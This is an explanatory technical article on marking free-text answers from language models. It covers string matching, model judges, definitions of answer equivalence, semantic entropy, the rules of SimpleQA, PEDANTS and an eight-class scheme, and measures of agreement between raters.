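# Judging whether free-text answers from language models are equivalent, and the biases of model judges

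## What it means to mark a free-text answer

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with their correct answers. Researchers put the questions to a model and publish the share it gets right as its score. A short program can mark the replies if the model only has to pick a letter from a list of options. But if the model answers in its own words, a person or another model has to read each reply and decide whether it is right. Many benchmarks now use a second language model for this, so the published score depends on how accurately that model marks as well as on how well the first one answers.

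The *reference answer* is the answer that comes with the question and counts as correct. The *candidate answer* is the free text that needs marking, and the *generator* is the model that wrote it. A *model judge* is a language model that marks another model's answer.

Suppose the question is which agency J. Edgar Hoover directed until 1972, and the reference answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation". Four models answer "the FBI", "Hoover headed the Federal Bureau of Investigation until his death", "the FBI or the CIA", and "the CIA". Most people would readily pass the first two and fail the last. A program that requires an exact match would fail all four. A looser program that only searches for "FBI" would pass the third, and would also pass "the CIA, not the FBI". Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) use the same reference answer in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* to make the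 point that string-matching rules reject right answers and accept wrong ones.

Markers need to decide on a rule before they can mark the reply with two agencies. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that counts such a reply as incorrect. In one of its worked examples, the question is which Dutch player scored in a World Cup match, and a reply that names the scorer together with a teammate fails. The judge prompt in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) also fails a reply that gives several possible answers for the same target without choosing one. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) instead starts such a reply at a quarter of a mark.

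### Why nobody can list the correct wordings

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) formally defines marking a response R to a question Q as deciding whether R belongs to A_Q, the set of all correct outputs. If A_Q had only one member, comparing strings would be enough. In mathematics the set can be infinite, because infinitely many expressions equal the same number, but a program can often use algebra to check that two of them are equal. There is no comparable procedure for ordinary language. Correct answers to the Hoover question include "F.B.I.", "the Bureau", a misspelling, a reply in French, and any of these inside a sentence with a remark about Hoover's career.

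Adding synonyms to the reference answer helps, but the list stays incomplete. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of early-grade literacy knowledge, reports that some questions were found during development to lack valid answers in their lists. Many models kept giving the same unlisted synonym, which revealed the gaps. A valid wording that only one model uses would not stand out in that way, and that model would lose the mark.

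Multiple choice removes the difficulty of marking by accepting only one option. It also makes the task easier, because the model has to pick out the right answer from a list instead of producing it. Someone who could not have named the agency J. Edgar Hoover led may still choose the FBI over NASA and the Post Office.

Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to separate the correct option from the others without seeing the question. It was right 83% of the time on the second version of TruthfulQA, which has two options per question, and 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options yields 10%. This does not prove that models take such shortcuts when they see the question, but it does mean that a multiple-choice score can accurately measure multiple-choice performance and still be a poor guide to what a model would have written without seeing the options.

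### Four ways to mark

String comparison is the marking method that takes the least compute. A program checks whether the candidate equals the reference (exact match), contains it (containment) or shares enough words with it (token F1). The same input always gets the same verdict. Feng and colleagues tested exact match on 141 answers, of which people had judged 115 correct and 26 wrong. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Containment rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted 2 wrong ones. An exact match is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a miss is only weak evidence that it is wrong. For this reason, some evaluators run exact match first and send only the misses to a model judge, as *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) does for its search questions.

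Human markers have no trouble with "the FBI", and researchers check automatic methods against their judgments. But human marking is slow. The annotators who marked answers for Chandak and colleagues had the reference answer, web search and calculators, and still spent more than a minute on each response on average. At that pace, one person would need over 40 hours to mark one model's answers to a benchmark of 2,500 questions, and would have to start again for the next model. People also disagree. In the final test by Feng and colleagues, two annotators who independently looked up the facts gave different labels to 44 of 400 answers, and a third had to decide.

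In *reference-free judging*, the model judge sees the question and the candidate answer but no reference answer, so it has to determine for itself which agency Hoover ran. If it makes the same mistake as the generator, it will accept the error. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) tested judges on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. When the scoring rubric, including the official answer, was removed, the judges' reliability fell sharply and they gave higher scores. Reference-free judging is sometimes the only option, because many requests have no single right answer to store in advance. It can also be easier than comparing an answer with a reference. For example, if the task is to draw any network that contains a loop, checking for a loop is simple, but deciding whether the network has the same structure as a reference network can be very hard.

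In *answer matching*, the judge sees the reference answer and decides only whether the candidate matches it. The candidate matches if it could replace the reference as a reply to the question, a relation called *answer equivalence*. For the Hoover question, the judge needs to know what "FBI" stands for but doesn't need to know anything about Hoover. Prompts often tell the judge to stick to the comparison. The prompt in *CorpusQA* (2026) tells it to compare the two answers "without attempting to solve the original problem", and the one in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) forbids the use of outside knowledge. In tests by Chandak and colleagues, answer matching agreed with human markers much better than reference-free judging did.

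Answer matching measures whether an answer agrees with the reference, which is a reliable sign of truth only when the reference is current and complete. If it is out of date or incomplete, a judge that follows its instructions will reject a true answer. Feng and colleagues collected 26 answers that a dataset's labels marked as incorrect but that their annotators found factually right. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges with only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34, while judges that also received retrieved facts gave averages between 0.65 and 0.78.

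Evaluators often mix methods within one benchmark. *JFinBench* (2026), a set of Japanese financial certification exams, uses pattern matching for multiple choice and an equivalence judge for short answers. For essays, a model judge uses a rubric that lists key points, and the score is the share of those points that the essay covers.

### One answer at a time, or two side by side

A judge can also work in two formats. In *pointwise* judging, it marks one answer at a time with a yes or no, one of several categories, or a number of points. In *pairwise* judging, it chooses the better of two answers to the same question.

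Pairwise judging suits open-ended requests, where it is easier to decide which answer is better than whether an answer is correct. It shows which model people or judges prefer, but not how often either model is right. If one model answers "the CIA" and another "the Secret Service", a pairwise judge picks a winner whether or not either is correct, unless its prompt allows a tie. A benchmark that reports the percentage of questions answered correctly therefore needs pointwise verdicts. Both formats work with or without a reference answer, though judges without one most often compare two models' answers.

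### Benchmarks that depend on a model judge

Four well-known benchmarks rely on pointwise model judges, and all four use answer matching for at least some of their questions. For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues gave the judge the question, the reference and the candidate, and asked it to grade the candidate as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They also made grading easier by requiring each question to have only one right answer. For example, a writer had to ask in which city or at which company Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both correctly answer "where". The published test includes the judge's full prompt, so anyone who runs SimpleQA as published uses a model judge.

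*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 expert-level questions, of which about 24% are multiple choice and the rest ask for short answers. OpenAI's o3-mini judges the replies and allows for equivalent formats, such as a decimal in place of a fraction. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to decide whether two numbers, expressions or phrases are equivalent on olympiad problems. On research problems, GPT-5 awards points from a ten-point rubric, and seven points count as a success. Chandak and colleagues list BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of finding obscure facts on the web, and Humanity's Last Exam as early adopters of answer matching.

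Models were still marking these tests in 2026, but often not the models the designers chose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September, still includes Humanity's Last Exam. The official leaderboard, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), uses a January 2025 version of o3-mini as the judge. An unofficial web summary of results for Anthropic's earlier Claude Mythos Preview, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. Scale AI warns that the choice of judge and prompt could cause small differences on edge cases, such as how much numerical precision to require, and asks evaluators to document both.

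The judges vary even more for BrowseComp-Plus, a variant of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents to search. *ContextBudget* (2026) used Qwen3-32B, *DAGent* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 for borderline cases, and *Self-Retrospection Distillation* used GPT-5.6 Luna. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) kept the official prompt for the FrontierScience olympiad problems but had each model mark its own answers. It lists this as a limitation and re-scores the same answers with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a check. Comparing two published scores on the same benchmark therefore requires first checking which judge was used for each.

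### The two errors a judge can make

A judge that marks answers only as "correct" or "wrong" can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. For example, given 60 correct answers and 40 wrong ones, a judge might reject 6 of the correct answers and accept 12 of the wrong ones.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Truly wrong | 12 | 28 | 40 |
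| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of truly correct answers that the judge accepts, here 54/60 = 0.9. *Specificity* is the share of truly wrong answers that it rejects, here 28/40 = 0.7. The benchmark reports the total in the "accepts" column, so the generator scores 66 although only 60 of its answers are correct. The judge made 18 mistakes, but the score is only 6 points too high because the 6 wrongful rejections offset half of the 12 wrongful acceptances. A score can therefore be close to the true one even when the judge makes many mistakes.

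Judges are hard to rank on two measures at once, so statisticians often combine sensitivity and specificity into *Youden's J*, which is their sum minus one. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that accepts every answer has a J of 0, because its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0. A judge that flips a coin also has a J of 0. The judge in the table has a J of 0.6.

Real judges can err in the opposite direction from this one. Feng and colleagues tested a yes-or-no judge that saw only the references. Their error figures imply that it accepted about 80% of correct answers (a sensitivity of 0.80) and rejected about 97% of wrong ones (a specificity of 0.97). Given the same 60 correct and 40 wrong answers, such a judge would mark about 49 as correct.

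Estimating a judge's sensitivity and specificity requires checking the answers it accepts as well as those it rejects. Wei and colleagues had a person answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions and ran the replies through their judge, which rejected 56. They read all 56 and found that 15 were correct. More than a quarter of the rejections were therefore mistakes, although these mistakes affected only 1.5% of all the answers. The team assumed that the other 944 replies were correct. If so, the judge's sensitivity was about 0.98, but its specificity can't be estimated without checking those acceptances.

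## Deciding when two answers count as the same

Nobody can count a judge's errors without first settling which answers are truly correct. In answer matching, this means deciding when a candidate can stand in for the reference. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, proposed a definition for questions about a passage of text. Given the question and the passage, a candidate is a good answer in place of the reference if it meets two conditions:

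1. It contains at least as much relevant information as the reference and leaves out none of the relevant information in it.
2. It adds nothing misleading and no excessive superfluous information.

What counts as relevant depends on the question. If the question is what types of teachers are retiring the most, "secondary school" is equivalent to the reference "secondary school teachers", because the question already contains the word "teachers". But if the question is what else, besides many sunny days, is typical of the weather in Southern California, "rain" is not equivalent to the reference "infrequent rain", because it leaves out something the questioner needed. The passage can matter too. "Queen Bees" can replace "women" as an answer to who Nikola Tesla thought would run the world, but only because the passage shows that Tesla used the phrase as a metaphor.

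The definition is asymmetric because it allows a candidate answer to improve on the reference. When asked which acquired condition results in immunodeficiency, one system answered "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication". Raters accepted this answer, although the reference was just "HIV/AIDS". If the two were swapped, the short answer would omit part of the reference and could fail the first condition. A prompt that swaps the candidate and the reference therefore applies a different test.

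### The rating task

Bulian and colleagues turned the definition into four yes-or-no questions. Raters saw the question, the passage, the reference (as the "first answer") and the candidate (as the "second answer"), and had to decide:

1. Is the second answer completely different?
2. Would it convey at least the same information to the person asking, without leaving out anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous?
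3. Does it remove important information?
4. Does it add misleading or excessive superfluous information?

Raters stopped once they answered "yes" to either of the first two questions. The candidate counted as equivalent only if they answered "no" to the first and "yes" to the second. The last two questions recorded why a related answer was not equivalent. An earlier version asked only whether the second answer could replace the first, but this often confused raters. The team also left the word "equivalence" out of the task so that raters would not apply their own idea of it.

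The dataset has 23,260 ratings of 17,655 examples, all built from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. It excludes candidate answers that matched a reference answer exactly, but raters still judged 55% of the remaining pairs equivalent.

Two raters who marked the same example agreed 92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.84. The two figures are consistent. If raters accept 55% of pairs, two people marking at random at that rate would agree about half the time, and 92% is roughly 84% of the way from there to perfect agreement.

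Both figures come from only 2,503 examples, because most examples had a single rater. The candidate answers all came from one system, XLNet, which copies short phrases out of the passage. Raters may agree less about longer answers, such as three paragraphs from a chatbot.

### Two answers and no reference

Researchers sometimes need to compare two answers without a reference. For example, they may ask a model the same question ten times to find out how consistent it is. Neither answer is the standard, so a one-directional test doesn't fit. Instead, researchers usually check whether each answer *entails* the other. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is.

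Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, treat two answers as equivalent if each entails the other in the context of the question. The context is necessary because "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" only as a reply to a question such as "What is the capital of France?". They put the question before each answer and pass the pair to a small classifier, which labels each direction as entailment, neutral or contradiction. They checked the classifier against 300 hand-labelled examples from each of two datasets and found it about 93% and 95% accurate. When they made the answering model's sampling much more random, many answers became nonsensical, and the classifier's accuracy on 100 hand-checked cases fell to 61%.

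Kuhn and colleagues use these matches to compute *semantic entropy*, a measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning. They sample several answers, group those that match, and add up the probabilities within each group. If p(c) is the total probability of group c, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c).

Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three different answers. Grouping the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. The model's wording varies a lot, but it answers Paris 90% of the time.

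In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used the measure to predict which answers would be wrong. They sampled ten answers per question and used GPT-3.5 to decide entailment. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy was higher for a random wrong answer than for a random correct one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy over exact wordings. Grouping answers by meaning is therefore useful even when the groups are imperfect.

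Grouping can fail when one answer is more specific than another. Asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. Because the full date entails the year but not vice versa, the program put the two answers in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain, even though its answers were consistent.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, found that entailment classifiers can fail even when neither answer adds a fact. The classifiers gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to 1,000 pairs of correct answers of very different lengths, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives the example of two correct descriptions of mammals that fail the two-way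 test because one adds "like humans and dogs".

A looser version accepts entailment in either direction. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) takes the higher of the two entailment scores, on the grounds that one answer may add information while both contain the same relevant content. This would group "1998" with "1 October 1998", which strict entailment would separate even when the extra detail is harmless. But it would also match "somewhere in Europe" with "Paris", since the city entails the continent, even when the question asked for the city.

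Hoche and colleagues argue for comparing only the part of each answer that addresses the question, and they trained a model to do this. To build the training data, they assumed that all correct answers to a question are equivalent. This holds for "What is the capital of France?" but not for "Name a city in Europe", where "Oslo" and "Athens" are both correct but not equivalent.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared groups formed by strict two-way entailment with a human's groups, using both a language model and a smaller classifier to decide the matches. Agreement ranged from 0.61 to 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match, depending on the measure and the type of question.

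### Groups that depend on the order of comparison

Sorting answers into groups assumes that matching is *transitive*: if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Judged matches need not behave this way. Take three answers to the BSkyB question under the loose rule:

- A: "1 October 1998"
- B: "1998"
- C: "November 1998"

A matches B and B matches C, because both dates entail the year. But A and C contradict each other.

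The program by Kuhn and colleagues compares each new answer only with the first member of each existing group, so the order of the answers can change the grouping. Suppose answers A and C each match B but not each other. If B comes first, A and C both join its group. If the order is A, B, C, then B joins A, but C doesn't match A and starts its own group. With equal weight on each answer, the semantic entropy is 0 in the first case, which indicates perfect consistency, and 0.64 in the second, which indicates considerable doubt.

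Perfect two-way entailment would avoid this problem by putting A, B and C in three groups whatever their order. But real classifiers make mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that theirs sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent, so the groups may depend on order, though they saw no noticeable problem when they inspected the output. Rounding tolerances can cause the same problem. With a tolerance of 5%, for example, 100 matches 104 and 104 matches 108, but 100 does not match 108.

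*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) adds a claim to a group if it matches at least one member, and later breaks up large groups. Before that last step, the grouping can depend on the order of the claims. If B matches both A and C, but A and C don't match each other, the order A, B, C gives one group and A, C, B gives two. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for answers to questions about images, merges every chain of matches, so order doesn't matter. On its own, this would always put October and November together if a third answer matched both, so HEDGE adds a filter for contradictions.

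Marking every candidate answer against the same reference avoids having to decide whether two accepted answers also match each other.

### Three sets of marking rules

An entailment test can't determine whether "1998" is a good enough answer to a "when" question, because that depends on how specific an answer the question requires. Evaluators need to decide such cases before they see the answers, or each rater or judge will decide them differently.

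Wei and colleagues define SimpleQA's three grades. A *correct* answer fully contains the reference and does not contradict it. An *incorrect* answer contradicts the reference in any way, even if the contradiction is hedged. A *not attempted* answer does not fully contain the reference but does not contradict it either.

In *PEDANTS*, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) built an automatic marker around seven rules adapted from quiz competitions, mainly National Academic Quiz Tournaments and the television show *Jeopardy!* They looked for quiz rules that explained why a trained matcher from Bulian's team disagreed with human raters on 200 answers. They dropped rules that only apply to people answering in person, such as those on pronunciation.

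Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, sort answers into eight classes instead of passing or failing them. They illustrate the scheme with the request "Name three cities in Europe". If the reference is "Paris, Rome and Madrid", the classes look like this, from best to worst:

| Class | Example of a reply |
|---|---|
| Exact | Paris, Rome and Madrid |
| Equivalent | The capitals of France, Italy and Spain |
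| Alternative-correct | Oslo, Vienna and Athens |
| Overinclusive-valid | Paris, Rome and Madrid, which are all capitals |
| Partial | Paris and Rome |
| Overinclusive-invalid | Paris, Rome, Madrid and Cairo |
| Invalid | Cairo, Lima and Tokyo |
| Contradictory | There are no cities in Europe |

The first three classes rank about equally. Yotkova and colleagues let evaluators reorder neighbouring classes, such as partial and overinclusive-valid, to suit their purpose.

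The three schemes handle the common hard cases as follows.

| Hard case | SimpleQA | PEDANTS | Eight classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less detail than the reference | Correct if the question did not ask for the rest | Correct if the essential information is there | Partial if required information is missing |
| Numbers | Must agree to the reference's last significant figure | Must be exact unless the question asks for an approximation | No separate rule |
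| Another name for the same thing | Accepts typos and obvious short forms of names | Accepts widely recognised aliases | Equivalent |
| True extra detail | Correct | Correct | Overinclusive-valid |
| False extra claim | Incorrect if it contradicts the reference | Incorrect | Overinclusive-invalid |
| Right answer that the reference omits | No rule, since each question should have one answer | Correct | Alternative-correct |
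| Hedged right answer | Correct | No rule | No separate class |
| Refusal | Not attempted | No rule | No class |

Written rules reduce disagreement but don't eliminate it. Li and colleagues gave their annotators the seven rules with examples, and two annotators still disagreed on 801 of the 6,626 answers they both marked, or about one in eight.

### Detail, numbers and names

SimpleQA requires only the information that the question asks for. One question in its prompt asks which episode of a television series showed a wedding, and the reference is "Season 7, Episode 20: White Wedding". Either the season and episode numbers or the title is enough. When a question asks for a city, "San Francisco" passes without "California".

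The quiz rules also allow less detail, but their examples are hard to reconcile. They reject "a rock" for "a boulder" because a rock can be any size, but accept "endoscope" for "laparoscope", although "endoscope" is also the broader term. Experts at *Jeopardy!* first rejected "endoscope" and later accepted it. A judge could not derive both the "rock" and "endoscope" verdicts from a rule that the answer must include the "essential" information, so a marking guide needs examples close to the cases it will be used for. Feng and colleagues note that comparing answers with references can miss correct ones that are less specific.

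SimpleQA requires a numeric answer to match the reference to the reference's last significant figure. If the reference is "120k", then "115k" and "124k" are correct and "113k" is incorrect. "Around 100k" counts as not attempted, because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. However, one example in the grading prompt breaks this rule. It accepts "1.75" for a height of "1.73 m" to show that an answer may leave out the unit, even though the numbers differ in the last significant figure. A judge that learns from the examples could become more lenient than the rule.

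PEDANTS is stricter. When the reference answer for a giraffe's height is "16–20 feet", it rejects "18 feet" because the answer must be a range. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted "2018" for "March 25, 2018" even when the question called for a specific date. When they used GPT-4 to produce marked examples for their rules, it made the most mistakes on the numerical rule, often treating "2008–2010" and "2010" as the same.

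The rules for equivalence need to cover units explicitly. Bulian and colleagues count "0.5–1.4 m" as identical to "50–140 cm" when the question names no unit. If the question asks for centimetres, the evaluator has to decide whether to accept a correct length in metres.

Someone must decide how well known an alias has to be to count as correct. The quiz rules accept "JFK Airport" for "John F. Kennedy International Airport" and reject "Department of Mobile Vehicles" for "DMV". *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* instead has its judge accept any reply that matches an answer on the question's list. It also asks models to reply in one to three words, which leaves little room for extra claims. Names and numbers in another language or script need further rules.

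### Extra claims, hedges and lists

All three schemes accept true additions. One of SimpleQA's examples of a correct answer names Barack Obama's two daughters and adds their dates of birth. The reference contains only the names, so a judge that only compares the two texts can't tell whether the dates are right. An answer with the wrong year of birth wouldn't contradict the reference and would meet SimpleQA's definition of "correct", but a note in the prompt allows hedged answers only if they contain "no incorrect information". To apply that note, or to separate overinclusive-valid from overinclusive-invalid answers, the judge needs facts that aren't in the reference.

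Correct answers that are missing from the reference raise the same difficulty. PEDANTS accepts "2022" for a question about when the Golden State Warriors won the NBA championship, although the reference lists only 2015 and 2017. This rule is fair to the generator, but a judge needs knowledge of basketball to apply it. The judge therefore has to determine what is true, which answer matching was supposed to avoid.

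SimpleQA's single-answer questions mostly avoid such cases, but its rules are riskier when evaluators use them on other datasets. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) also uses SimpleQA's prompt for NQ-Open, whose questions come from real Google searches, which people type without checking that they have only one right answer.

Hedging does not change an answer's grade under SimpleQA. If a model is asked to name Barack Obama's children, "Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" is graded correct, while a reply that one of them may be called James is graded incorrect. Evaluators who want to reward confidence need to measure it separately.

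Like SimpleQA, PEDANTS rejects a list that includes a wrong item, such as "beetle and Formicidae" (the ant family) when the reference is "beetle". Bulian's raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" and considered the added cause useful information. An evaluator could therefore accept a list only if every item is right, provided the judge can check each one.

Some prompts are much more lenient. The one in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) was designed for long replies, and it tells the judge to mark an answer correct if "any part" of it agrees with the correct answer. It also supplies a known incorrect answer and tells the judge to mark agreement with that as incorrect. If the correct answer is "the FBI" and the incorrect one is "the CIA", then "the FBI or the CIA" fits the criteria for both correct and incorrect.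 Two authors marked 235 responses by the same criteria, and the judge agreed with one 90% of the time and with the other 86%. This is evidence that the judge applied the criteria much as people did, but it doesn't show whether the criteria suit another benchmark.

### Partial answers, refusals and false premises

SimpleQA's definitions and examples conflict on partial answers. Suppose the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children and the reference answer is "Malia and Sasha". The reply "Malia" fits the definition of "not attempted" because it omits part of the reference without contradicting it, but the grading prompt lists it as incorrect, perhaps because giving one name implies that there is only one child. A reply that names Malia and says it doesn't know the other daughter's name counts as not attempted. *Cortex* (2026) uses a shortened SimpleQA prompt that classifies "incomplete"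 answers as incorrect. Two teams can therefore both report SimpleQA scores but grade the same partial answer differently.

The choice can matter a great deal. Yotkova and colleagues had people classify answers from three older models to about 1,000 questions. Their published counts make it possible to work out the share of "correct" answers under increasingly generous rules:

| Classes that count as correct | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
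|---|---|---|---|
| Exact and equivalent | 37.9% | 31.6% | 34.4% |
| Also alternative-correct | 61.5% | 41.8% | 58.7% |
| Also overinclusive-valid | 82.8% | 53.3% | 81.2% |
| Also partial | 86.5% | 78.4% | 88.5% |

Accepting partial answers raises Gemini's score by 25 points and GPT-4o's by less than 4. It also moves Qwen ahead of GPT-4o, though a two-point gap on 1,000 questions is too small to settle which is better. Almost a quarter of GPT-4o's answers were right but different from the reference, so a judge that accepted only the reference answer would have scored it much lower. The questions came from multiple-choice tests, and removing the options probably left many with several good answers. Only one person labelled each answer, so the boundaries between classes are uncertain.

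An evaluation needs one rule for identifying refusals and another for scoring them. SimpleQA reports the percentage of correct answers among all questions and among attempted questions. In the 2024 results, GPT-4o led Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the first measure by 38.2% to 28.9%, while Claude led on the second by 44.5% to 38.0%. Claude left 35% of the questions unattempted, against 1% for GPT-4o. Which model ranks higher depends on how bad the evaluator considers a wrong answer compared with no answer.

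Wei and colleagues suggest making that judgment explicit by giving a correct answer 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −p. On their figures, Claude overtakes GPT-4o once p exceeds about 0.38. Guessing raises a model's score on average only if its chance of being right is greater than p/(1 + p), so with p = 9 it should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. Wei and colleagues also combine the two shares into a single F-score, but warn that this score rewards guessing whenever a model is at least 50% sure.

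The eight-class scheme has no class for "I don't know". It also puts replies that reject the question's premise in the lowest class, which is unfair if the premise is false. For example, a model asked when J. Edgar Hoover became director of the CIA should reply that he never did. If the reference answer says the same, the reply is equivalent to it, but the scheme's wording also makes the reply contradictory. Neither SimpleQA nor PEDANTS has a rule for questions with false premises. An evaluator who includes such questions should write a reference answer that names the false premise and require the judge to fail any reply that accepts it.

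### One date under three sets of rules

Li and colleagues give an example in which a model answers "2021" to the question "When did Joe Biden become the president of the US?" and the reference answer is "Jan 20, 2021".

An answer that gives only the year when the reference is a full date is graded differently under different schemes. PEDANTS marks it incorrect because dates must be exact. Under SimpleQA's definitions it is "not attempted", because it lacks the full reference but does not contradict it. The eight-class scheme grades it as partial, which ranks above a reply that gives the full date but adds a false claim.

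SimpleQA's judge may not follow the definition either. When Wei and colleagues checked human replies that the judge had marked incorrect, seven did not fully answer the question, for example by giving only the year when the question asked for the month and year. As a simpler remedy, SimpleQA's question writers asked "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". If the question asks in what year Biden became president, "2021" is a complete answer under all three sets of rules.

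## Collecting human verdicts to check a judge against

To measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity, an evaluator needs a set of real answers with human verdicts that are more reliable than the judge's. The evaluator usually samples the answers, writes the marking rules, trains the raters, has two people mark at least some of the answers, and then settles and records their disagreements.

### Choosing the answers

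The sample should include answers to both easy and hard questions from every generator the judge will mark. A judge may be accurate on a generator that replies in three words but inaccurate on one that writes three paragraphs, and a sample of short replies would not show this. Including more generators adds little to the cost, because most of the expense is human marking time.

Wrong answers are often scarce. If a generator gets 95% of questions right, 200 random answers include only about ten wrong ones, and the estimate of the judge's specificity depends on those ten. Adding harder questions or weaker generators provides more wrong answers.

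Evaluators can also pick extra answers that the judge rejected, but they then have to weight the results. The judge in the earlier example had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and it accepted 66 of every 100 answers. If people check 100 answers that it accepted and 100 that it rejected, they will find about 82 correct answers in the first group and 18 in the second. Without weights, sensitivity and specificity both come out at 0.82. Weighting the accepted and rejected groups 66 to 34 restores the true figures. Evaluators therefore have to record how they selected each answer.

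### From rules to settled verdicts

A short pilot, which takes a few hours, is the easiest way to finish the rules. Two or three people mark the same few dozen answers, compare their verdicts, and add a rule or an example for each case they disagreed on. Without a pilot, some of the judge's apparent errors will be differences between raters.

New raters can train on the pilot answers, as long as those answers stay out of the final set. They mark the answers, see the settled verdicts and discuss their mistakes. Raters who skip this training learn as they mark, so their early verdicts may follow a different standard from their later ones. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend experts where possible and highly trained crowd workers at a minimum. Experts can be expensive. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SciEGQA*, a test of questions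 about scientific papers, used 12 annotators and 24 domain experts to produce 1,623 questions with answers and marked evidence.

While marking, raters should not see the judge's verdict or the name of the model that wrote the answer, since either could sway them. The main burden is time. At the pace of Chandak and colleagues' annotators, one person needs at least five hours to mark 300 answers, and a second full round doubles that.

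A second round of marking is worth paying for. When two raters give opposite yes-or-no verdicts, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 11% of answers, as Feng and colleagues' annotators did, a single rater is wrong on at least 5.5% of answers on average. A perfect judge checked against that rater would appear to make just as many mistakes. If the budget covers double marking for only a third of the answers, the evaluator can still use that third to estimate how unreliable the verdicts on the rest are.

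A third person can settle disagreements between two annotators with little extra work, because only the disputed answers need another review. When Yu and colleagues audited 500 automatically written questions, two annotators reviewed each question independently and a third resolved any conflicts.

Keeping the original verdicts takes almost no effort. The file should hold each rater's verdict and identifier, the final verdict and the reason for it. An evaluator who keeps only the final verdicts can't calculate agreement between raters, spot a rater whose standards drifted, or check whether the judge's errors fell on answers that people also found hard. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) note in *AltRA-Test* that many existing datasets leave out who gave each label.

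### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be high by luck. Two people who each accepted 95% of answers at random, without reading them, would agree about 90% of the time. Chance-corrected measures remove this effect:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

As with Krippendorff's alpha, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Anything worse than chance gives a negative result.

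*Cohen's kappa* and *Scott's pi* both use this formula but calculate expected agreement differently. If one rater accepts a share p of the answers and the other a share q, expected agreement for kappa is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Pi replaces both shares with their average, m, which gives m² + (1 − m)². The two measures are equal when the raters accept the same share. If one accepts 60%, the other accepts 80% and they agree on 80% of answers, kappa is 0.55 and pi is 0.52. Pi is lower because its expected agreement is calculated as if both raters were equally lenient. Krippendorff's alpha is almost the same as pi for two raters and a large sample, but also works with more raters, missing verdicts and ordered scales.

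All three measures depend heavily on how lopsided the verdicts are. Here are two pairs of raters who each marked 100 answers:

| | Each rater accepts 95 | Each rater accepts 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 91 | 46 |
| Both reject | 1 | 46 |
| They disagree | 8 | 8 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Expected agreement | 90.5% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.16 | 0.84 |

Two pairs of raters with very different kappas may be equally careful. If two raters each misjudge 4% of answers independently, they agree about 92% of the time whatever the mix of right and wrong answers, because 0.96² + 0.04² ≈ 0.92. Their kappa is about 0.85 on an even mix but about 0.2 on a sample where they accept 95% of answers, so kappa alone would make them look careless on the second sample.

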